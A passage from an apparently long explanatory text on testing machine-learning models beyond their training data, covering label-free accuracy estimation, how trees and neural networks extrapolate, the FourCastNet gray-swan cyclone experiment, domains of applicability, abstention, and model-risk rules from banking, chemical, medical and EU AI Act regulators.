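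**Confidence methods** estimate accuracy on new data from the model's own probabilities. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. A refinement sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases below it equals the model's known error rate, then uses the share of new cases below it as the estimated error rate. If the known error rate is 8% and 12% of new cases fall below the threshold, the estimated error rate is 12%. This assumes that a given confidence level corresponds to the same error rate on the new data as on the labelled data.

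**Disagreement methods** compare the predictions of several models. When two yes/no models disagree about a patient, exactly one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of cases where they disagree. Some methods use the disagreement between two training runs as an estimate of the error. This estimate is accurate only if the models disagree with each other as often as they are wrong, and it fails if they share a fault.

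Model B is a hard test for all of them. At the second hospital its true error is 50%, up from 20%.

| Method | Assumption | Result for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Same relation between inputs and outcome, and old patients of every new kind | 20%, from the half of patients who have a counterpart at the first hospital |
| Error predictor | The fault resembles one that the tester simulated | No warning, because the outputs have the same distribution as before |
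| Average confidence | Confidence means the same as before | 20%, because every prediction is still 0.8 or 0.2 |
| Disagreement with model A | The two models make different errors | At least 30%, if model A's error is still 20% |

Simulating the fault wouldn't make the error predictor work. If the tester scrambled the printed marks in the first hospital's data, model B would still return 0.8 for half of the patients and 0.2 for the rest, so the percentiles would be the same whether its error was 20% or 50%. Disagreement is the only one of the four that signals a problem, and only because model A uses the shadow, whereas two copies of model B would agree about every patient.

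*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also found that confidence-based methods tend to underestimate the error when conditions change. Its own method measures how far the mix of predicted labels has moved from the mix of labels in training. If 40% of training cases were positive and the detector now calls 60% positive, at least 20% of its answers must be wrong, provided the true share is still 40%. This method would also raise no alarm for model B, because model B calls half of the patients ill at both hospitals.

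Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, criticise earlier methods for relying solely on the tested model's outputs, which become more biased as the data shift. They combine the tested model's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, and measure how well the tested model agrees with the combination. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods on a range of datasets. This method is based on disagreement between models, and it should work best when the foundation model's faults differ from those of the tested model. In both comparisons the team's own method performed best, so independent comparisons would be useful.

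*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method that assumes the data change gradually, so it can link each new batch of cases to the labelled ones through the batches in between. The method also estimates its own uncertainty and selects the cases that contribute most to it, so that their outcomes can be collected. Even a small number of outcomes can be very informative. In the easy-and-hard example, the outcomes of 200 randomly chosen patients would typically place the error between about 13% and 23%. This estimate is rough, but it requires no assumption about how the new hospital differs from the old one.

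## Probing behaviour where there are no data

A hospital can use outcomes from 200 patients to test how a model does on the kinds of patients it already treats. Nobody has outcomes for a flood larger than any on record, but a flood model will still return a prediction for one. The training data hardly constrain that prediction, so it depends mostly on the type of model the developers chose.

### How different models continue the same curve

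Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is (v/10)², where v is its speed in km/h. The car needs 25 m to stop from 50 km/h and 100 m from 100 km/h. Developers fit several models to data from cars driven at every speed from 0 to 100 km/h, and all of them do well on held-out cars. The table shows the models' predictions, in metres, for faster cars.

| Speed (km/h) | True distance | Tree ensemble | ReLU network | Complete drift to a constant |
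|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 144 | 98 | 140 | 33 |
| 150 | 225 | 98 | 200 | 33 |
| 200 | 400 | 98 | 300 | 33 |

In a decision tree, every speed above the last split falls in the same leaf and gets that leaf's average. If the training data in that leaf range from 98 to 100 km/h, the tree returns 98 m for a car at 120 km/h and for one at 2,000 km/h. Random forests and boosted trees behave the same way because they combine the outputs of many trees.

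Most simple neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues beyond the data. At 100 km/h the braking curve rises by 2 m per km/h, so the network adds about 2 m for every further km/h. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, fitted straight lines to the predictions of such networks outside the training range, and the R² was always above 0.99. They also proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line in any direction from the origin. The networks therefore got quadratic, cosine and square-root functions wrong outside the data.

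The networks got linear functions right, provided the training data extended in every direction. When one input was constant in training, the errors were much larger. The dormant input of the separation theorem is also constant in training, so a network can respond wrongly to it even if nobody planted a fault.

A classifier usually extrapolates along a straight line in the log-odds, so its confidence becomes extreme far from the data. If the log-odds are 1 at the edge of the data (a probability of 73%) and rise by 1 with each further step, the probability five steps out is 99.8%. Networks built from other types of unit can extrapolate unexpectedly. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides of the data when measured, although the shape of a single unit suggests that the network should flatten out on one side.

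Networks for images and text often do something else. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to drift towards a constant. The constant is close to the best answer anyone could give without looking at the input. With squared error that is the average outcome, 33 m in the braking example, and for a classifier it is the share of each class in the training data. (Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, so the last column of the table shows only what complete drift would mean. A network that reads a single speed should follow the straight line.)

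To measure how unfamiliar a dataset was, the team trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart, and 1 means it always can. Across eight datasets, higher scores went with predictions closer to the constant. The team's explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants built into those layers dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network.

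This result differs from the one for straight lines, although both studies include networks with ReLU units. This is probably because Xu and colleagues moved ever further along a line, so the input kept growing, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of picture. The theory from Kang and colleagues also covers only inputs of limited size.

Whether drifting to the average is cautious depends on the outcome. If 6% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, a model that drifts to the average predicts a 6% risk for the patients least like its training data, which a doctor would find reassuring.

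### Extreme inputs and corner cases

A tester with query access can find out which of these patterns a model follows by pushing an input past its training limit. For the braking model, four queries at 100, 120, 150 and 200 km/h are enough to distinguish a flat line from a sloping one. The tester can check the predictions against physics, since braking distance should quadruple when speed doubles. Between 100 and 200 km/h, the tree ensemble's prediction stays the same and the ReLU network's triples.

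Pushing inputs past their limits one at a time misses corner cases, in which several inputs are unusual together. With 20 inputs, testing every pair at each combination of their highest and lowest values takes 760 queries. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should write such cases for the specific task, as software engineers do, and rank them by how much harm a failure would cause. Average accuracy gives misreading a drinks can on the road the same weight as misreading a pedestrian, so a system with 99% accuracy can still have severe faults within the remaining 1%.

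It is hard to find inputs that are extreme but still possible. For weather, Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm and use gradients from a weather model to find small changes in the starting conditions that lead to a chosen outcome. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With small changes, it turned west in the simulation, like Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Hakim and Agrawal propose using such storms for emergency planning and as training data, among other uses. They would also make good test inputs, although they are only as credible as the weather model that produced them.

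### Graded corruption

An advantage of corrupting real inputs by degrees is that the tester usually still knows the right answer. For example, a photograph of a car still shows a car after the tester adds noise to it. The tester applies the corruption at several strengths, runs the model at each, and plots accuracy and average confidence against strength.

Accuracy and average confidence should fall together as the inputs become more corrupted. If accuracy drops from 90% to 50% while average confidence drops only from 90% to 85%, the confidence scores will give users little warning that a dirty camera is causing errors. Kang and colleagues applied increasing amounts of rotation or noise to handwritten sixes and photographs of cars, and their networks' predictions moved steadily towards the constant. Networks that also predicted their own margin of error predicted a wider one as the corruption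 increased, as a tester would hope.

Testing at a single strength of corruption, such as the pixelation in the retraining experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, shows only that a model fails at that strength. Testing at a series of strengths also shows where the failure starts, so the developer can state a limit. However, strong corruption can change the right answer (a six turned upside down is a nine). These tests also cover only the kinds of damage that the tester thought of, and they reveal little about events unlike those in the training data, such as a stronger storm than any before.

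### Removing the strongest storms from training

For events of that sort, developers can remove a whole regime from the training data, retrain the model, and test it on the real events they removed or on later ones like them. These events have known outcomes, unlike invented extremes.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as input. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. The training data were ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2015. They made five versions of these data and trained five networks on each, with different random starting weights. Each of the 25 networks took about a week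 to train on four graphics processors.

| Training data | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random | 25% of samples, none with strong storms | About the same as Full |
| No strong storms | All samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, also 25% | Much too weak |
| No strong Pacific storms | The same, but only for the Western Pacific | In between, for storms in that ocean |
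| No strong Atlantic storms | The same, but only for the North Atlantic | In between, for storms in that ocean |

A pressure of 988 hPa corresponds roughly to a Category 3 storm in ERA5, so the third group of networks had trained only on Category 1 and 2 storms. The random removal was a control, and it showed that having less data was not itself the problem.

The test covered all 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, the team's threshold for Category 5. For each training set, five networks ran from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, giving 5,100 forecasts from each of two starting times, one day before the storm passed 988 hPa and one day after. The networks trained without strong storms had some skill on the first day when started from the earlier time. Once the real pressure neared 988 hPa, their forecast storms almost stopped strengthening and barely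 went below 980 hPa. At the later starting time, the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, and they forecast that it would weaken.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h within a day. In almost all of the 255 forecasts from the Full and Random networks, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa at some point. In the forecasts from networks trained without strong storms, it stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The paper classes the storm in those forecasts as a moderate Category 3, while a later summary by Sun and colleagues puts it at Category 2. Either way, people in the path of a Category 5 hurricane would have received a forecast of a much weaker one, with no sign of an error.

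The difference did not show up in the usual scores. The Full, Random and no-strong-storm networks were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms, and they predicted the paths of the strong storms about equally well.

Checking the range of the inputs would not have helped either, because the team had left mid-latitude storms in the training data, and pressures below 988 hPa are common in those storms. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water. Low pressure also goes with high wind much more closely in the tropics. The networks apparently couldn't apply what they had learned from one kind of storm to the other, though some learning did transfer between oceans. Networks trained without strong Pacific storms still forecast that every Pacific test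 storm would strengthen, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as the Full networks.

The experiment covered one network and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other weather models because they learn in much the same way, but did not test any of them. The experiment also evaluates a training procedure rather than a finished model, so a buyer with only query access can't repeat it but can ask the developer for the result.

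### Later tests of AI weather models

The clearest later parallel had a more favourable result. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built a network that takes the first hours of a rainstorm in southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. They removed the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical removed storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its peak intensity, and this share did not fall systematically as storms got more severe. The task was easier than FourCastNet's in one important respect, because the team told the network to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme.

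Models also seem able to apply what they learn from one region to another. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) summarises a follow-up study by Sun and colleagues of the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. The training data did include rain that heavy from other parts of the world.

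This distinction matters in a dispute about AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that three AI models underestimated heat, cold and wind records, and that the error grew with the margin by which the record was broken. They concluded that such models have a structural difficulty with extrapolation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues reply in *Beyond the record* (2026) that choosing cases by their outcome produces this pattern even with an ideal forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to reach 38 °C or 42 °C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40 °C. It is two degrees too low on days that reach 42 °C, so a study of only those days will find a bias even though the forecast can't be improved.

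Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, and scored them on all days, including those without a record. For heat and cold records over land in 2022, the AI systems beat the leading physics-based ensemble at almost every margin and lead time. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records got more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) finds the same for heat. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to scoring: physics-based models typically do better when a study scores only days on which an extreme occurred, and AI models typically do better when a study penalises false alarms more heavily than misses.

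The argument about selection is convincing, but it doesn't undermine the cyclone experiment. Sun and colleagues tested every group of networks on storms selected in the same way, so selection can't explain why only the networks trained without strong storms failed so badly. Van Velthoven and colleagues studied local records, many of which may have had counterparts elsewhere in the training data. They did not remove any regime from training, and neither did Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026). In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, the latter found that FGN, a recent AI system, predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. A model that predicts rare events well may therefore still fail on kinds of events that are absent from its training data.

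### Reporting when an input is outside the data

None of the models in these studies signals that it is extrapolating. In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022), Roozbeh Yousefzadeh makes the case that users need to know, and asks whether anyone can trust a recommended treatment for a patient older or younger than everyone in the training data. His boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training cases. A case x is inside it if x is a weighted average of training cases,

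$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,$$

and a standard optimisation routine can check whether such weights exist. A model could run this check on each input and report the result along with its prediction.

Checking whether a case lies inside the hull can detect unusual combinations of inputs. For example, a hospital's training data might include patients of all ages, but only dialysis patients who are over 50. Any average of training cases with the value "yes" for dialysis must then consist entirely of dialysis patients, so its age is over 50. A 30-year-old on dialysis is therefore outside the hull. According to Yousefzadeh, models in several social applications extrapolate in this sense for a large share of cases. He also examines subsets of the inputs, which shows users whether a person is unusual in age, race or something else.

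Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, object that with many inputs practically every new case is outside. Some geometry shows why. If the training cases lie in a ball, their hull fits inside a collection of smaller balls, one per case, with at most half the radius. With d inputs, each of these has at most 1/2ᵈ of the volume of the large ball. For N training cases spread evenly through the ball, it follows that

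$$P(\text{new case inside the hull}) \le \frac{N}{2^d}.$$

For a million cases and 30 inputs, this is less than 0.1%. Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem that about 2^(d/2)/d cases are needed for d inputs, or 11 trillion for 100 inputs. The bound shows that even 11 trillion cases would be far too few for evenly spread data, so their objection is stronger than the theorem suggests.

Real data are not evenly spread, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked image collections. They took the features that a trained network computes from a million ImageNet photographs, picked some of those features at random, and counted how many of 100,000 test photographs fell inside the hull. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since image networks classify such photographs well, they conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will do.

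A yes-or-no test of whether a photograph lies outside the convex hull of the training data doesn't show how far outside it is. *Over-parameterization* (2022) accepts that all test images are outside but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited", which suggests reporting a distance instead. The yes-or-no test still works for models with few inputs. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) recommends it for assessing generalisation but calls it useless once there are more inputs than training cases. A hull check could reasonably accompany a risk score with six inputs and thousands of patients, but not an image model.

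### Setting a domain of applicability

A model's domain of applicability is the set of inputs and conditions, stated in advance, for which the developer claims the model is reliable. Chemists' regulators have long asked for one, and chemists commonly set its limits with simple geometric rules.

The simplest method is a **range check**, which counts a case as inside the training data if each of its inputs lies between the lowest and highest values seen in training. A user can do this by eye, but it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range, such as a 30-year-old on dialysis.

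**Distance** rules measure how far a new case is from the nearest training case and compare that distance with a limit, such as the 95th percentile of the training cases' distances to their own nearest neighbours. The developer first has to put the inputs on a common scale, because otherwise an input measured in large numbers dominates the distance. When there are many inputs, these rules tend to miss a single extreme value. For example, if a model has 100 independent, normally distributed inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random cases has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 28. A new case with one input five standard deviations from its mean adds only about 24 to the average squared distance.

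**Leverage** comes from linear regression and measures how far a case is from the centre of the training data, taking correlations between inputs into account. Let X be the table of n training cases, with a column of ones added, and let p be its number of columns. The leverage of a case x, and the usual limit for it, are

$$h(x) = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x, \qquad h^{*} = \frac{3p}{n}.$$

The training cases have an average leverage of p/n, so the limit of 3p/n is three times the average. For 1,000 cars driven at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 100 km/h, the limit is 3 × 2/1,000 = 0.006. A car at 200 km/h has a leverage of 0.028, well above the limit. A car at 110 km/h has a leverage of 0.005 and counts as inside, although no car in the data went that fast. The leverage reaches the limit at about 115 km/h.

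Leverage does better with correlated inputs. In the earlier example of two readings that never differ by more than 0.05 in the data, the model had a fault that appeared when they differed by more than 0.2. Near the middle of the data, leverage exceeds the limit once the readings differ by about 0.08, so the check gives a warning before the fault appears. But leverage assumes that the data form a single cloud. If a hospital trained its model on equal numbers of five-year-olds and 65-year-olds, a 35-year-old would be exactly at the centre and have the lowest possible leverage.

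| New case | Ranges | Convex hull | Leverage | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car at 200 km/h | outside | outside | outside | outside |
| Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 | inside | outside | outside | outside |
| A 35-year-old, with training ages of 5 and 65 | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| A car at 80 km/h on a wet road | inside | inside | inside | inside |

All these rules describe where the training data are, not where the model is accurate. Developers can test whether the two are related by sorting cases with known outcomes by distance or leverage and checking whether the error rises. If it doesn't, the limit excludes cases for no good reason. In the Dubai forecasts, a model performed well outside a local limit, and the cyclone experiment shows how much the choice of variables for the limit matters.

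### Detectors and declining to answer

Images and text have too many dimensions for these rules, so developers use off-distribution detectors, which score how unusual each input is. The simplest score is the model's own confidence. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers were less confident on unfamiliar images, which would be expected if predictions drift towards the average. This score may be unreliable, though, because ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, which makes them very confident on some inputs far from the data. Other detectors estimate how densely the training data cover the region around the input, or measure the strength of the signals inside the network, which requires more than query access.

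Anyone using a detector has to choose a limit beyond which the model abstains, meaning that it gives no prediction and the case goes to a person. Suppose a hospital sets the limit so that the model abstains on 5% of familiar patients and 80% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 patients are unfamiliar, the model abstains on 80 of them and on 495 familiar patients. Only 14% of its abstentions are for unfamiliar patients, and it still gives predictions for the other 20 unfamiliar patients. Staff who see mostly needless abstentions may start to ignore the reason for them.

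Kang and colleagues propose a way to get abstention without a separate detector. They train the network to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the network picks the highest predicted reward and p is the probability that its best class is right, it should answer only when

$$p - 4(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.8.$$

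With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. A network whose predictions drift to the average on an unfamiliar input will predict about −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it will abstain. The team report surprisingly good results from this simple method, but it depends on the drift happening, and they can't yet fully explain when it does. A tester can check by giving the network increasingly corrupted inputs and counting how often it abstains.

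### Familiar inputs with a different outcome

The car on a wet road passes every check in the table because the model's only input is speed, and 80 km/h is an ordinary speed. On a dry road the car needs 64 m to stop. If the wet surface halves the grip, the car needs 128 m, but the model still predicts 64 m. A better detector would not help, because ranges, distances, leverage and detectors all use only the inputs, which are the same on both roads.

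In medicine, a new treatment protocol can cause this concept shift. A developer who foresees it can add the missing input or write the condition into the domain of applicability, such as "dry roads only" or "hospitals that use the 2024 protocol". A person then has to check the condition because the model can't.

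## What regulators ask for

A developer who restricts a braking model to dry roads is stating the model's domain of applicability. In some industries, regulators expect such a statement before they accept a model's predictions, while in others they mainly ask for good performance on new data. Some official texts are binding laws or regulations, and an agency or a court can penalise an organisation that breaks them. Others are guidance on what an agency considers good practice, and ignoring it is not an offence in itself.

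### Banking

US bank regulators once had unusually detailed guidance on testing models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. It is better known as SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, adopted the same tests in 2017 in guidance with the same title.

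The 2011 guidance covered both input dependence and off-distribution behaviour. Where it suited the model, banks were expected to make small changes to the inputs and check that the output stayed within an expected range. The guidance also recommended changing several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions. Banks had to test models in scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations", and extreme input values "should be evaluated to identify any boundaries of model effectiveness".

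Tests that make small changes to inputs reveal different faults from tests that use extreme values. In the earlier model with two readings, changing one reading of a real case by 0.1 never triggers the fault, but testing that reading over its full range reveals it immediately.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks how to respond to bad results. If a model might be unstable in some circumstances, managers should consider changing it, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If they were too severe to fix, it should reject the model. The agencies also said that good results on held-out data were not a substitute for back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers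 had not used.

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, doesn't mention sensitivity analysis, extreme inputs or stress tests of models. Its examples of testing are evaluating the model on held-out and later data, comparing alternative assumptions and methods, and looking critically at the data. A bank can judge whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it or, where that is impractical, by using "interpretability measures" or comparing the model with others.

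| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to inputs | Sensitivity analysis, where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Extreme inputs and unusual scenarios | Both included in testing | Not mentioned |
| Use before validation is complete | Possible if, for example, data are too scarce, with compensating controls | Possible in circumstances such as an urgent business need, with attention to limitations and controls |
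| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Banks | All sizes, with less expected of simpler banks | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The 2011 guidance already had a provision for using a model before validation, so this one is less of a change than it seems. An urgent business need is a looser reason than a lack of data, though, because it can apply even when a bank has plenty of data.

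The loss of the tests for extreme inputs matters more. Suppose a bank trains a boosted-tree model to predict defaults, using years in which unemployment was between 4% and 6%. The model does well on data from the following year, when unemployment is 5%. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should also have tested it at a much higher unemployment rate, such as 12%. The model would have predicted the same default rate as at 6%, because trees don't extrapolate, and the bank would have known not to rely on it in a recession. Banks can still run this test, but the guidance no longer suggests it. The ongoing monitoring described in the 2026 guidance would reveal the problem only after unemployment had risen and borrowers had begun to default.

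These tests are also well suited to models that banks buy from vendors, because trying extreme inputs requires only the ability to query the model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still considers it sound practice for banks to understand a vendor's model and check its outcomes.

Both versions are guidance, but the agencies gave the 2011 version more weight. The Federal Reserve intended supervisors to use it in assessing how banks managed model risk, and it refers to "supervisory expectations" and to standards that banks should satisfy. The 2026 version states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A supervisor could presumably still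 object to a bank that had never tested an important model under stress, but would have no written expectation to cite and would have to show that the practice was unsafe.

US law has a binding rule about how one input may affect a credit score. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a scoring system may use an applicant's age, but may not assign a negative value to the age of anyone 62 or over. In particular, it can't score their age less favourably than that of the most favoured younger age group. Anyone who can query the model can look for violations by changing only the age of an invented applicant, as in the tests of stated expectations. The same regulations entitle rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender with a black-box model therefore has to find out which inputs drove each rejection, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau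 and colleagues shows that some popular methods for doing this can be unreliable.

### Generative AI in banks

The 2026 guidance covers a neural network that scores loan applicants, but it excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies describe both as novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, mentions plans to ask for information on how banks use both kinds of AI.

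In November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that partly fills this gap. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", which, as defined in a footnote, covers the technologies previously called artificial intelligence. According to the OCC (2026), the strength of a bank's controls could depend on the harm a failure or misuse would cause. By this standard, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

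Two features of the framework are relevant to validation. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes the concern that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its vendor keeps updating it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Average scores can hide such events, but monitoring detects them only once the system is in use. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

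### Chemicals

Regulators of chemicals were among the first to make the domain of applicability a standard part of describing a model. A (Q)SAR model, short for (quantitative) structure–activity relationship, predicts a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, often to avoid a test on animals. In 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, agreed that a (Q)SAR model proposed for regulatory use should come with five things:

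1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property that the model predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. appropriate measures of goodness of fit, robustness and predictivity;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

Accuracy falls under the fourth principle. The third concerns behaviour off the training distribution, which developers usually address using ranges, distances or leverage. The fifth concerns input dependence, because it calls for an explanation of why the inputs should affect the outcome in the way the model implies. For example, many simple models of toxicity to fish use a measure of how much more readily a substance dissolves in fat than in water. Fat-soluble substances accumulate in cell membranes and disrupt them, so predicted toxicity should rise with this measure.

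How a substance causes harm also helps to set the model's domain. Some substances are toxic because they react with proteins, and they can be far more harmful than their solubility in fat suggests. Such a substance can pass a range check on solubility and still get a badly wrong prediction. The OECD's 2007 guidance therefore treats mechanism as one possible limit of the domain, along with measured properties and structure.

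The words "if possible" allow black-box models. A developer who can't explain a neural network's predictions in chemical terms can still propose the model, but has to define where it applies.

The OECD's principles concern models, but a regulator usually has to judge a prediction for one substance. In 2023, the OECD added a (Q)SAR assessment framework with separate principles for predictions. These require correct input, a substance within the model's domain, a reliable prediction, and a result that suits the regulatory purpose. A regulator should therefore reject even a good model's prediction if, for example, someone entered the wrong chemical structure.

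The European Union has made part of the non-binding OECD principles a legal requirement. Under Annex XI of REACH, its main law on chemicals, a company may submit a (Q)SAR result in place of a laboratory test only if the model is scientifically valid, the company can show that the substance falls within the model's domain of applicability, the result is adequate for the purpose and the documentation is sufficient.

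Drug regulators use these models to screen impurities that might damage DNA. The international guideline ICH M7 calls for predictions from two complementary models, one based on expert rules and one on statistics, and both should follow the OECD principles. If neither raises an alert, the company can usually treat the impurity as harmless to DNA without a laboratory test. Using two kinds of model makes sense because models built in different ways are less likely to share a mistake, which is also why model A could expose model B's fault.

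### Medicine

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published two draft guidance documents on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* covers medical devices and recommends, among other things, test data that are independent of the development data and separate results for relevant groups of patients. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products* covers models that produce evidence about a drug. Neither draft is binding, and the final versions would not be either, because FDA guidance contains recommendations and companies may meet the law in another way.

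The FDA's draft guidance on drugs sets out seven steps for deciding whether a model is credible enough for a particular use, instead of a fixed list of tests. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home without overnight monitoring. The model's influence and the consequences of an error are both high, so the company would need strong evidence. The plan that the company proposes and discusses with the FDA determines whether that evidence includes checks of input dependence or of the model's behaviour on unusual patients.

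Some binding rules apply to particular types of device. For example, US regulations for software that moves urgent radiology scans to the front of the queue require the labelling to describe situations in which the device may fail, such as with poor images or certain groups of patients. The manufacturer therefore has to know something about how the model behaves in those situations.

Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) describe good practice in more detail in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*. All three worked at the FDA, but their paper is not agency guidance. They warn against test data that resemble the training data too closely, which can happen when developers split one database at random or take both sets from one hospital. They prefer data from many sites in different regions. They also describe a fault much like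 model B's, in which the images of all the ill patients come from one instrument and carry a label identifying it. They advise looking for such labels in the training data, which requires access to those data.

They recommend measuring the same patient repeatedly before the main accuracy study. If a phone app gives one mole a risk of 0.3 and then 0.6 from two similar photographs, the app is too unstable to trust, whichever answer is closer to the truth. The test needs no diagnosis, so it is easy to run. Chen and colleagues call it a basic type of stress test and note that image models may also be sensitive to rotation, lighting and noise. It is an invariance test, but a weak one for finding shortcuts. Model B would pass it because the printed mark is the same in every copy of a scan.

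Chen and colleagues also point out that a device can improve its apparent accuracy by declining difficult cases. Suppose two skin apps use the same diagnostic algorithm on 100 patients with a disease. The first app grades every photograph and detects 80 cases. The second rejects ten photographs as too poor to grade, all from the 20 cases that the first app missed, so it detects 80 of the remaining 90, or 89%. They suggest reporting how many cases the device rejected and recalculating its performance as if it had got all of them wrong, which brings the second app back to 80%. The same correction would be useful for any model that abstains on unfamiliar inputs.

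Chen and colleagues describe an acceptance criterion for accuracy that takes the size of the study into account. The developer sets a performance goal in advance, and the device passes only if the lower confidence limit for its performance exceeds that goal. If the goal is to detect 80% of cases, a device that detects 180 of 200 cases passes, because its 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 94%. A device that detects 18 of 20 cases has the same observed rate but fails, because its interval starts at about 68%. Developers could set similar criteria for tests of input dependence, although Chen and colleagues apply theirs only to accuracy.

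### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, imposes its main technical duties on high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires such a system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. Where appropriate, developers must also protect it against manipulated training data and inputs designed to mislead it.

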